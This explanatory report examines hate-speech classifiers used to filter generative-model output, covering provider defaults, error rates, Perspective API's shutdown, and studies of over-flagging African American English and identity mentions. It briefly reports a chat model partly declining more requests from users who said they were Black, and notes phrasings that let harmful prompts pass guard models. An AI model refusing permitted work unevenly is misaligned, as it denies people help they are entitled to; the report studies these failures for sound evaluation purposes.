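# Side effects of using hate-speech classifiers to filter the output of generative models

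## What a hate-speech classifier does and where it is attached to a text generator

A hate-speech classifier is a program that scores how likely a text is to be hateful. News sites and forums adopted these programs to sort reader comments. Developers of generative models, the systems behind chatbots and writing assistants, now use the same kind of program as an output filter, running it on what their models produce and holding back whatever scores too high.

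Output filters block some harmless text and let some hateful text through. They are more likely to block harmless text if it is in African American English or simply mentions gay or Muslim people, while coded or implied hatred often passes. Because readers see only the text that passes the filter, these mistakes change what the model can produce for them in practice.

### One response, from the model to the reader

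Suppose a student asks a homework app to summarise a civil-rights speech. The language model writes a paragraph, which the app sends to a classifier before showing it to the student. The classifier returns a number for each category of harm. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide documents a free service in which each number lies between 0 and 1, and a higher number means more confidence that the text belongs in the category.

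To turn the score into a decision, someone has to set a threshold above which a text counts as hateful. Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments*, an add-on for comment sections, by default rejects anything that scores above 0.8. Guard models, which are language models trained or prompted to judge whether a text breaks a safety policy, answer in words, so a score has to be derived from their answers. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* model card explains that for Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, the probability of the first token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer serves as the score for "unsafe". The developer then sets a threshold on that probability.

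The student sees the paragraph if it scores below the threshold, but if it scores above, the outcome depends on the product. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, which covers the OpenAI models that Microsoft sells through its Azure cloud, the app normally receives a code indicating that the filter acted instead of any text. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, lets developers replace a blocked response with their own message, according to its *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. An app can also ask the model to try again. If an app requests several responses at once, Microsoft's service withholds the ones that fail and returns the rest.

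OpenAI leaves the choice to the developer. Its model generates text as usual, and the scores arrive alongside it. In its guide, OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals, not as automatic blocking decisions, partly because a refusal can be flagged if it discusses the harmful content the model is refusing to produce.

Chat products usually display text while the model is still writing, which complicates filtering. OpenAI's scores are available only after the whole response is written, so an app that streams the text will already have shown it. Microsoft's filter releases a streamed response in segments and stops at the first one that fails, which can leave the student with an incomplete summary. If the filter is down or too slow, the response goes out unfiltered, with an error message that the app has to check for.

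### Hate speech and toxicity

Hate speech attacks people for belonging to a group. Toxicity is broader and has more to do with manners. The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". This definition suits comments under a news article better than dialogue in a chatbot-written story, because the story has no discussion for anyone to leave.

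Toxicity and hate speech overlap, but they are not the same. For example, "You cook like an idiot" is toxic but not hateful, while a polite paragraph proposing that members of one religion lose the vote is hateful and may contain no rude words. Perspective has a separate score for "identity attack", which is closer to hate speech, but its main score is for toxicity.

Other developers define hate speech in their own category lists. OpenAI limits hate to content based on race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status or caste, and counts hateful content about other groups, such as chess players, as harassment. Google's *Safety settings* for its Gemini models reserves "hate speech" for content that promotes violence or incites hatred. Amazon's category is broader. AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* includes text that criticises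 a person or group on the basis of an identity, and puts demeaning language in general under "insults". A sentence faulting a religious group for its marriage customs could therefore meet Amazon's definition but not Google's. Two filters can classify the same text differently even when each applies its own definition correctly, and a finding about a toxicity classifier does not necessarily hold for a hate-speech classifier.

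### Where a classifier can enter

Developers can attach a classifier before the model answers, while it answers, afterwards, or long before, while they are still building the model.

The first possible check is on the user's prompt, which is called input filtering. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the system intercepts the prompt before it reaches the model and blocks the request or issues a warning if a guard judges it unsafe. Input filtering uses the same classifiers as output filtering, and so shares their errors, but it judges what the user wrote. A check on the finished response, like the one in the homework app, is output filtering in the plain sense.

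A classifier can also act during decoding, while the model is picking its response one token at a time. One version of Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from Alibaba's Qwen team, works this way. It labels each token safe, unsafe or potentially controversial as soon as the main model produces it, so the system can cut a response off midway (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). This is still output filtering, since the guard classifies text that already exists. DExperts, a steering method, instead shifts the probabilities of the next token so that toxic continuations become less likely. Steering doesn't block finished text or change the main model's weights, so it is neither an output filter nor a training-time fix.

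The remaining places to attach a classifier are in training. Developers can score the texts they plan to train on and remove those above a threshold. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann et al., 2026), a paper on what the tool's closure means for research, notes that Google, including DeepMind, has reported doing this with Perspective. Because the filtering happens before training, the model cannot learn from any text the classifier wrongly flags. Lucy Vasserman, who leads engineering at Jigsaw, warned in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* that because online abuse often targets certain identities, removing toxic text can also remove ordinary discussion of them, and the resulting model may struggle to talk about those identities at all.

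Finally, developers can use a classifier's toxicity score as part of the reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, they train a reward model on people's judgements of responses and then adjust the language model towards responses that earn high scores. With the toxicity score included, the language model learns to avoid text that the classifier would flag. Like selecting training data, this is a training-time fix. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this kind of training, which changes the model itself but can require a great deal of human data and computation, with external guards, which can enforce a policy without changing the model.

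### What developers switch on

The large providers all offer output filters, but their defaults differ considerably. By default, Microsoft applies its hate filter to both prompts and responses. The filter sorts text into four severity levels (safe, low, medium and high) and blocks medium and high. Microsoft's example of medium is "Old people should not be hired to work, especially with computers." The low level, which passes by default, includes slurs quoted in dictionaries or research papers, text that describes identity groups positively or defends them, and stereotypes and prejudiced opinions. A developer who tightens the filter to block stereotypes therefore risks also blocking text that defends those groups.

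Google, by contrast, leaves its adjustable filters, including the one for hate speech, off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, citing the models' "inherent safety." Certain protections, such as those for child safety, always apply. When a developer turns the hate-speech filter on, it acts on the probability that the text is unsafe, regardless of how severe the harm would be. Google illustrates the difference with two sentences about a robot. The one saying the robot "punched me" may get a higher probability, although many readers would find "slashed me up" more severe.

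Amazon offers filters that check prompts and responses for hate and insults, at a strength the developer chooses. At the highest strength, the filters block even text they flag with low confidence. A "detect" mode reports what the filters would have caught but blocks nothing, so developers can look for errors before deployment. According to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the filters do not cover a model's intermediate reasoning.

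These defaults and options show that output filtering is a current product feature, and that the provider's default and the developer's settings together determine the threshold. They are not evidence of how many applications run with the filter on or at what strength.

### The two error rates

The counts below are invented. They describe a classifier that has read 1,000 responses, of which 50 are hateful.

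| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful responses | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless responses | 95 | 855 | 950 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the classifier wrongly flags, here 95 out of 950, or 10%. The false negative rate is the share of hateful texts that it misses, here 10 out of 50, or 20%. The rates have different denominators, so neither can be calculated from the other. Raising the threshold generally lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate. When a filter acts on a false positive, it blocks harmless text, which is called over-blocking.

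An overall false positive rate can hide a large gap between groups. Suppose that 100 of the 950 harmless responses are in African American English (AAE), and that the classifier flags 30 of those and 65 of the other 850. The false positive rate is then 30% for AAE and just under 8% for the other responses, although the overall rate is 10%.

African American English (AAE) is a rule-governed variety of English spoken by many Black Americans. In "they be playing ball after school", for example, "be" marks a habit. Over-blocking also affects identity mentions, which are words or phrases that name a social group, as in "my uncle is gay and teaches chemistry". It affects reclaimed slurs too, which members of a group use among themselves without contempt. For example, one lesbian might wish another a happy birthday as "my favourite d—e". False negatives are concentrated in coded hate speech, which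 relies on in-group terms, allusion or implication. The sentence "Funny how this street was safe until *they* moved in", for example, contains no slurs or other offensive words.

In the studies that Hartmann and colleagues review, Perspective flagged African American English, LGBTQ content and reclaimed slurs too often, and missed hate against marginalised groups. It also scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97.

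### The end of Perspective API

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017 for online conversations between people, and moderators at the *New York Times* and Reddit used it to pick out comments for review. As language models spread, researchers began using it to score generated text. In the RealToxicityPrompts test, they give a model the first half of a sentence and have Perspective score the model's continuations. According to Tech Brew, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all used Perspective to help evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data.

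The service closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI capabilities and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Jigsaw offers users no direct help in moving to another service.

Once Perspective shuts down, researchers lose their standard measure of toxicity. Nobody outside Google will be able to score new texts with it or rerun old experiments to check the years of published results that rely on it. To limit the damage, Hartmann and colleagues, who surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective, have released its scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets. These give later classifiers a fixed baseline for comparison. Outsiders can measure that the tool over-flags a dialect but cannot establish why, because Jigsaw never documented who labelled the training texts or what instructions they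 had. Hartmann and colleagues ask Jigsaw to release the model versions and labelling guidelines before they become unavailable.

Comparisons between toxicity scores were unreliable well before the closure, because Jigsaw retrained the model behind Perspective without telling users. If a team compares its language model's score with one from a rival's older paper, and Perspective changed in between, the gap may come from the classifier and not from the models. When researchers used a newer version of Perspective to rescore every model on HELM, a widely used benchmark, the ranking of the models changed.

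Developers have used Perspective both to clean a model's training data and to grade the finished model, which creates a different weakness. If the classifier wrongly labels a dialect as toxic, the cleaning removes text in that dialect, and the model then scores better for not producing it. Hartmann and colleagues call this circular evaluation. They base their argument on a reading of the literature and leave measuring the size of the effect to others.

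No single successor has taken Perspective's place. Developers now choose among several classifiers, most of them guard models:

- **omni-moderation**, OpenAI's free hosted service, which OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* describes as based on GPT-4o. It reads text and images.
- **Llama Guard**, from Meta. Version 4 filters both prompts and responses, as NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* page sets out.
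- **ShieldGemma**, from Google, which its developers trained mainly on English.
- **WildGuard**, from the Allen Institute for AI, which judges prompts and responses.
- **Qwen3Guard**, from Alibaba, which comes in a version that reads whole responses and the version that reads token by token.
- **gpt-oss-safeguard**, a pair of models that anyone can download. Developers supply a written policy and the models reason about whether a text breaks it, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025).

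These tools do not solve the problem of comparison, however accurate they are. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind omni-moderation and warns that policies built on its scores may need recalibrating. A downloaded guard model stays fixed, but if it takes its definition of hate from a written prompt, changing the wording changes what it measures. Hartmann and colleagues find that developers track prompt versions no more carefully than they tracked model versions.

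## How classifiers learn to score minority dialects as toxic

Researchers have traced the over-flagging of African American English (AAE) in public collections of tweets, where anyone can examine both the texts and the labels. In these collections, the problem starts with the annotators, who read each tweet and mark it as offensive or harmless. Annotators who don't know AAE may mistake an ordinary sentence for a rude one. A classifier trained on thousands of their labels learns to associate the dialect's words and spellings with toxicity, so it overestimates the toxicity of harmless text that contains them.

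In African American English (AAE), "his ass" can simply mean "him". *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card et al., 2019) reports that Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6%.

### How the labels go wrong

Sap and colleagues studied two widely used collections of tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000, both labelled by paid online workers. Neither collection recorded the tweets' dialect, so they inferred it with a statistical model from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016). The model was trained on some 60 million location-tagged tweets matched to US census data, and learned which words are typical of areas with many Black, white, Hispanic or Asian residents. It estimates how closely a new tweet's wording resembles each group's. Sap and colleagues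 treated tweets that scored high for the Black group's wording as African American English (AAE) and compared them with "white-aligned" tweets.

In the smaller collection, a tweet's AAE score had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive". In the larger collection, its correlation with "abusive" was 0.35. Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection. Among tweets that the annotators had not labelled offensive, the first classifier marked 46.3% of those in AAE as offensive, compared with 9.0% of the white-aligned ones. The second classifier's false positive rates for "abusive" were 26.0% for AAE tweets and 4.5% for white-aligned ones.

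These rates are measured against the annotators' labels, so the classifiers over-flagged AAE even relative to labels that were already biased against it. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would have missed this, because the first classifier was more accurate on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned ones (87.5%). Its accuracy was higher on AAE tweets because annotators had labelled the great majority of them offensive, so a classifier that nearly always predicted "offensive" was nearly always right.

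A correlation between dialect and labels does not prove that annotators were mistaken, so Sap and colleagues tested whether information about dialect or race changed their ratings. Three separate groups of workers rated 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweets, another also saw each tweet's inferred dialect, and the third also saw a note on the author's likely race. With no added information, 42.5% of the ratings of tweets in African American English said that the tweet could offend someone. The share fell to 33.1% when workers saw the dialect and to 30.1% when they saw the likely race. Only the note about race made a statistically significant difference to whether workers said a tweet offended them personally.

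Annotators therefore label the same text differently depending on what they believe about the speaker. It is less certain how much of the drop reflects better understanding, because the instructions also told workers that certain words are considered harmless in AAE, and some may have just followed that hint. Others may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, a possibility Sap and colleagues raise. About three quarters of the workers were white, and the experiment does not show how AAE speakers would have labelled the tweets.

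Unfamiliarity, too, is probably only part of the explanation. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026), a review of moderation errors across languages and dialects, cites a 2022 study by Sap and others in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Their labels would push a classifier towards both kinds of error.

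*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) suggests that the problem extended beyond one or two badly made datasets. The researchers trained a simple word-based classifier on each of five datasets and tested all five classifiers on tweets from users whose wording resembled that of Black or white areas. One classifier marked 4.9% of the Black-aligned tweets as hate speech, compared with 1.9% of the white-aligned ones. Together, the classifiers had eleven negative categories, and they assigned Black-aligned tweets to nine of these more often than white-aligned tweets.

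The classifiers in both 2019 studies were small models trained on a few years of Twitter data, and developers today mostly use much larger ones. The studies remain the best account of how the error arises, but their percentages are weak evidence of how often a filter in use in 2026 makes it.

### Correcting the classifier or correcting the labels

If the labels are at fault, a developer can either change the labels or keep them and try to stop the classifier from relying on dialect. Zhou and colleagues (2021) compared the two approaches in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*.

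The first approach, debiasing, includes methods that filter the training set, keeping only a subset of examples chosen by how easily a model learns them. Another method trains a helper model only on the suspected shortcut, here dialect, and then trains the main classifier alongside it so that the main classifier learns patterns the shortcut cannot explain. None of these methods changes the labels, so a harmless tweet that annotators marked as toxic remains in the training data as an example of toxicity unless filtering removes it.

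For the second approach, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, rewrite AAE tweets in standard English. If a tweet was labeled toxic but a classifier judged the rewritten version harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless. They reasoned that dialect alone should not make a tweet toxic. This changed 954 labels, and they then trained an ordinary classifier on the corrected data.

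| Training method | False positive rate on AAE tweets |
|---|---|
| Original labels, no debiasing | 16.84% |
| Original labels, best debiasing method | 13.71% |
| Corrected labels, no debiasing | 12.69% |

Relabelling did better than the best debiasing method, but only by about one percentage point, and most of the false positives remained. The difference in effort may be more telling, since a rough correction of fewer than a thousand labels slightly outperformed techniques designed to reduce bias.

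Programs produced the corrected labels without anyone reading the tweets first. If GPT-3 dropped an insult while rewriting a tweet, an abusive original would be labelled harmless. The classifier that labelled the rewritten tweets was also trained on the flawed labels, so its mistakes could carry over into the new ones. When Zhou and colleagues checked a sample of 50 changed labels by hand, they agreed with 84% of the changes. The procedure is useful for testing where the error comes from, but it is a poor substitute for annotators who speak the dialect when building a production filter.

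### Separating dialect from topic and swearing

The studies of tweets share a weakness because they identify AAE by its vocabulary. Their "AAE" and "white-aligned" samples may also differ in topic and amount of swearing, so a classifier that reacted only to swear words could still flag one sample more than the other.

Davidson and colleagues found the in-group spelling of the n-word in about 2.25% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones, and "b*tch" in 1.7% and 0.5%. When they compared only tweets containing the same word, the gap in how classifiers labeled the two groups' tweets usually shrank but did not disappear. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (Davidson and Bhattacharya, 2020) found that certain topics were both more common in AAE tweets and more likely to be labeled abusive.

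For each word in the vocabulary, Sap and colleagues removed all tweets containing it and recalculated the correlations between dialect and label. The correlation between African American English (AAE) and the label "abusive" remained after every removal, but the correlation with "hateful" fell from 0.14 to 0.05 when they left out tweets with the in-group spellings of the n-word. In that collection, the apparent bias against AAE in judgements of hate is largely a reaction to one reclaimed slur, while the bias in judgements of abusiveness is broader.

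In the other check, Sap and colleagues avoided inferring dialect by running their classifiers on 5.4 million tweets from survey participants who had stated their race. The classifier trained on the smaller collection labeled Black participants' tweets "offensive" about 1.5 times as often as white participants' tweets. With inferred dialect, the ratio had been about two. The dialect model therefore does not explain the whole gap, although topic and swearing could still account for part of it.

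The most recent benchmark of this type has the same limits. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a toxicity classifier trained on comments that Jigsaw released for a public competition. Ghimire used the dialect model of Blodgett and colleagues to select 10,000 tweets in AAE and 10,000 in standard English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for standard English, which Ghimire reports as 1.8 times higher. The ratio for "identity hate" was 8.8, but the averages were 0.046 and 0.005, both far below any threshold a developer would be likely to choose. Ghimire also found a higher false positive rate for AAE at every threshold between the extremes, but this calculation assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, and some surely were not. The results show that a classifier people can still download for free scores the two samples very differently, but they do not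 establish how much of the difference is due to dialect.

Identifying a dialect by its grammar better separates it from the subjects its speakers often discuss. *Learning to Recognize Dialect Features* (2020) describes programs that detect constructions such as a missing "be". A more direct method is to use matched pairs, which express the same content in each dialect. Ghimire wrote a few, such as "She is at the library studying" and "She at the library studying", for an interactive demonstration, but the benchmark itself compares unrelated tweets.

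### What matched pairs show

In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) ran the largest recent matched-pair test. They took 4,616 prompts for image generators, roughly half of them harmful, and had GPT-5.4 rewrite each one in five dialects of English, including AAE. They then put the original and rewritten prompts through three text filters: NSFW-T, a small open classifier; LatentGuard, which compares a prompt with a list of harmful concepts; and OpenAI's moderation service.

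| Filter | Harmless prompts flagged: standard English | Harmless prompts flagged: AAE | Harmful prompts caught: standard English | Harmful prompts caught: AAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T | 15.6% | 32.4% | 71.6% | 88.1% |
| LatentGuard | 3.8% | 8.1% | 37.3% | 52.4% |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.2% | 0.1% | 30.0% | 26.9% |

Rewriting a harmless prompt in AAE doubled the chance that NSFW-T would flag it. In one example, a description of a boy on a skateboard scored 0.05 in standard English and 0.92 in AAE. Topic cannot explain the difference, because it was the same in both versions. OpenAI's service flagged almost no harmless prompts in either version, but it missed slightly more of the harmful ones in AAE, which leaves speakers of the dialect with somewhat weaker protection.

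Kim and colleagues also tested whether the filters perform worse on any unusual text, not just dialect. They added random typing errors to the standard prompts until a separate language model scored them as being as far from the originals as the dialect versions were. The errors left NSFW-T's false positive rate almost unchanged. However, they accounted for a little over a third of the drop in harmful prompts caught by OpenAI's service, so the effect of dialect there is smaller than the drop shown in the table.

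Among the other dialects, NSFW-T flagged far more harmless prompts in Chicano English (43.8%) than in standard English, about as many in Indian English, and fewer in Jamaican English. How often a dialect is flagged evidently depends on which features it has and what the classifier learned to associate with them, not on non-standard grammar alone.

Kim and colleagues also retrained the model behind NSFW-T, and their results suggest that annotators' mistakes are not the only source of dialect bias. Each rewritten prompt kept the label of its original, so no annotator could misjudge the dialect. Even so, when they trained the classifier on standard English only, its false positive rates on the dialects differed from the standard rate by an average of 11.5 percentage points. Once dialect prompts made up just 1% of the training data, the difference fell below 0.2 points. A classifier can therefore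 go wrong simply because it has never seen a dialect, and a small amount of correctly labelled text may largely fix the problem. The task was easy, though, and most versions of the classifier scored close to 100%. The same language model had written the dialect prompts for both training and testing, and these prompts varied much less than real speech does.

No native speakers wrote or checked the prompts, and some of the AAE versions change more than the dialect. "Exhausted" becomes "tired as hell", and the boy on the skateboard does "a sick jump trick and stuff". Image prompts are also very different from the paragraphs that a chatbot writes. The study is good evidence that wording alone can change a filter's decision, but its percentages may not apply to the output of language models.

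### Language models as judges

The available tests only partly show whether large language models can recognise a dialect without mistaking it for toxicity. These models might be expected to do so, since they were trained on far more text than the classifiers of 2019.

In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) studied vocabulary rather than grammar. They collected tweets in which non-binary people used slurs without apparent contempt, turned them into 109 templates, and filled each template with different LGBTQ+ slurs. Six gender-queer annotators judged 15.5% of the resulting posts harmful if the author belonged to the group the slur names, and 82.4% if the author did not.

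Dorn and colleagues then used three language models (GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral) and two toxicity classifiers (Perspective and Detoxify) to score the posts. All five did worst on posts whose wording showed that the author belonged to the group, for instance by saying "us". Of the posts of this kind that GPT-3.5 flagged, only about one in twenty was harmful. Telling the language models that the author belonged to the group helped little. Adding worked examples with explanations helped GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2 more, but still left many errors.

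These figures probably overstate the everyday error rate, because Dorn and colleagues built their templates from tweets that Detoxify had already scored as highly toxic. The models are also old. However, *Policy Over Purpose (2026)*, an audit of how newer models handle reclaimed slurs, found that their agreement with human judgement was close to chance. The audit included the guard models ShieldGemma and WildGuard, and the systems it covered did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Output filters also face a difficulty that social media moderators do not, because a model writes the text and whether a slur counts as in-group speech depends on the user or fictional character the model is writing for.

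Regional usage leads classifiers both to flag harmless text and to miss harmful text. In their work on TWGuard, Chu and colleagues tested guard models on 665 prompts from Taiwan, most of them real. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 2.6% of the harmless prompts and missed 43.6% of the harmful ones. About 69% of the prompts it missed were phrased as mock-innocent questions, a convention of Taiwanese internet forums. Qwen3Guard, set to treat "controversial" text as unsafe, missed fewer harmful prompts but wrongly flagged 21 harmless ones (3.9%). Eighteen of those 21 concerned politics, including a request for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president.

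Chu and colleagues then trained Llama Guard 3 further on about 16,000 local examples to produce TWGuard, which missed 6% of the harmful prompts and flagged 0.2% of the harmless ones. This agrees with the evidence from Kim and colleagues that exposure to local usage helps. The results may overstate TWGuard's advantage, since the training and test prompts came from the same pool. Chu and colleagues also drew their harmless prompts from texts that earlier classifiers had scored low, which would leave out many of the harmless texts that a filter is most likely to flag. They tested only prompts, not responses.

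For AAE the evidence is thinner. There appears to be no published test that runs current guard models such as Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard on responses in AAE and matched responses in standard English. Several studies come near it:

- Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, asked three general-purpose language models to judge toxicity across many dialects. The models said that dialect had influenced their judgement in about 23% of cases for standard English and 62% for a group of dialects from the south-eastern United States. These are the models' own reports, which may not match what actually drove their scores.
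- *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) found that the best-performing emotion classifiers wrongly detected anger and disgust more often in tweets with many AAE features. Emotion is a different target from toxicity, but the mistake is similar.
- *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) measured how often a chat model partly declined a request. It did so for 5.3% of prompts in AAE and 4.3% of control prompts, but for 28.6% when users stated that they were Black. This concerns a model's own behaviour, with no filter involved.
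- Sabadin and colleagues tested two current guard models along with three other systems, but compared eleven languages and no dialects of English.

It is therefore unclear whether today's guard models over-flag AAE, and the result for OpenAI's service is a reason not to assume that they all do. Sabadin and colleagues point out that raising the threshold to flag a dialect less often also lets through more of the abuse aimed at its speakers.

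## Why harmless mentions of identity groups are blocked

A classifier can learn to flag harmless text even if annotators labelled every training example correctly. People who write abuse often name the group they are attacking, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" are more common in toxic comments than in ordinary ones. A classifier trained on those comments can learn to treat these words as signs of toxicity and give "I am a gay man" a high score. This is sampling bias, because the problem comes from which texts the training data contains.

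### How a group's name raises a score

Researchers at Jigsaw found this problem in early versions of their own toxicity classifier. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, examined 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of comments overall. About one comment in ten was toxic. In a round 10,000 comments, those proportions give the following counts:

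| | Toxic | Harmless | Total | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "gay" | 30 | 20 | 50 | 60% |
| Does not contain "gay" | 970 | 8,980 | 9,950 | 9.7% |
| All comments | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 | 10% |

With no information about a comment, a classifier's best estimate of the chance that it is toxic is 10%. If the only information is that the comment contains "gay", the best estimate is 60%. The other words in "I am a gay man" are ordinary and probably appear about as often in toxic comments as in harmless ones, so they barely lower the estimate. With a threshold of 50%, the classifier would flag the sentence.

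Real classifiers base their scores on more than one word. The one that Dixon and colleagues studied was a small neural network that could, in principle, have learned to distinguish an insult from a self-description. But its training data contained few harmless uses of "gay", so ignoring the context caused few errors for training to correct.

The imbalance varied by term. "Queer" was five times as common in toxic comments as in comments overall, and "Muslim" was twice as common, while "atheist" was slightly less common.

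### Adding harmless examples

To remedy this, Dixon and colleagues added harmless text containing the affected terms until text with each term was no more likely to be toxic than the average comment. In the table above, that would take about 250 more harmless comments containing "gay", so that 30 out of 300 were toxic. They used 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed were harmless. When they had 1,000 passages labelled as a check, 99.5% were harmless. They also matched the passages to the comments by length, because toxic comments tend to be short.

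To test the result, they inserted about 50 identity terms into template sentences such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" and "I hate all ___". This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. As in a matched-pair test, only the term varies, so any difference in error rates comes from the term. They then added up how far each term's false positive rate was from the overall rate:

Σ |FPR − FPR(term)|

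A total of zero would mean that the classifier treated every term alike. The added passages cut the total by 29%, from 74.13 to 52.94, so most of the unevenness between terms remained. The classifier stayed about as good at separating toxic from harmless comments in general. When the researchers instead added the same number of random Wikipedia passages, the total rose slightly, so the improvement came from the choice of passages and not from the extra data.

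Dixon and colleagues point out that the harm from a biased classifier depends on how it is used. If a website deletes every comment that scores above a threshold, people will find it harder to discuss gay life there. If moderators instead use the scores to decide which comments to review first, comments containing "gay" might be published sooner than others. An output filter that blocks text automatically works like the website that deletes comments.

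### Measuring bias without a threshold

Because false positive rates depend on the threshold, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, proposed five measures that use the scores directly. Three are versions of a standard statistic called AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The measures differ in which texts they compare:

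- Toxic and harmless texts that both mention the group. A low AUC means that the classifier cannot tell abuse of the group from ordinary discussion of it.
- Harmless texts that mention the group and toxic texts that do not. A low AUC points to false positives for the group.
- Toxic texts that mention the group and harmless texts that do not. A low AUC points to false negatives.
- Harmless texts with harmless texts, and toxic texts with toxic texts. These two measures, called average equality gaps, run from −0.5 to 0.5. Zero means that mentioning the group makes no overall difference to the ranking, and 0.5 means that texts mentioning it always score higher.

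Borkan and colleagues used these measures to compare the first version of Perspective with the sixth, which Jigsaw had trained with added harmless examples. On template sentences, the AUC that detects false positives rose from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay" and from 0.43 to 0.91 for "homosexual". The 0.43 means that the first version usually scored a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" above a toxic sentence about someone else.

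The equality gap for harmless sentences containing "gay", however, fell only from 0.48 to 0.47. These sentences still received higher toxicity scores than other harmless sentences about 97% of the time. The repair had lowered their scores below those of most toxic sentences, but not to the level of other harmless ones, so a developer who chose a low threshold could still block them disproportionately.

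Borkan and colleagues also tested both versions on real comments. They collected 1.8 million, and people marked which identities about 450,000 of them mentioned. Overall, 8% of the comments were toxic, compared with 28% of those that mentioned gay people and 21% of those that mentioned transgender people. The newer version did better on comments under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added the most examples, but its results changed much less when comments of all lengths were included. For some groups, including Black and Asian people, it did not improve even on short comments, because Jigsaw had added no harmless text about them.

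The classifiers in both studies are long out of date.

### An audit of five moderation services

*Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader and more recent test of services that developers use to filter generated text. The test covered Perspective, Google Cloud's text moderation, OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard, and Anthropic's Claude, a general-purpose model run with a moderation prompt published by Anthropic. It used text about nine groups: men, women, white people, non-white people, Christians, non-Christian religions, straight people, LGBT people and disabled people.

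The researchers used two kinds of text. The first was a set of 543,859 conventional moderation examples, mostly short online comments. Most came from the collection that Borkan and colleagues built, and the rest included Dixon and colleagues' template sentences. The second was a set of 23,722 texts meant to resemble what people might ask a generative model to write. These were mainly plot summaries of films and television episodes, along with a test set that OpenAI released.

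For each group, Proebsting and colleagues calculated a speech-suppression ratio:

speech suppression = false positive rate for texts about the group ÷ false positive rate for all texts

If a service wrongly flags 5% of all harmless texts and 10% of harmless texts about disabled people, the ratio for disability is 2. A ratio of 1 means the service wrongly flags harmless texts about the group at the same rate as harmless texts overall. The table gives the highest ratio for each service that returns a yes-or-no verdict, with approximate false positive rates.

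| Service | Type of text | All harmless texts flagged | Worst-affected group | Group's harmless texts flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Conventional | 20% | Non-Christian religions | 44% | 2.19 |
| Llama Guard | Conventional | 20% | White people | 47% | 2.33 |
| Claude | Conventional | 30% | White people | 60% | 1.97 |
| OpenAI | Generative-style | 3% | Men | 16% | 5.05 |
| Llama Guard | Generative-style | 6% | Non-Christian religions | 15% | 2.35 |
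| Claude | Generative-style | 8% | Men | 25% | 2.96 |

The ratios and the counts in the paper's appendix are enough to calculate most of the group rates and Claude's overall rate on conventional text. Proebsting and colleagues give that overall rate as 60%, which cannot be right, because a ratio of 1.97 would then put a group's rate at 118%.

OpenAI's service has the highest ratio in the table, 5.05, but the lowest overall error rate. It wrongly flagged about one in six generative-style texts about men. Llama Guard's ratio for conventional texts about white people was less than half as large, but it wrongly flagged nearly half of those texts. Ratios can also be based on very few cases. In one small set of television summaries, a single flagged summary gave OpenAI's service a ratio of 78 for Christians. A developer therefore needs the underlying rates as well as the ratio.

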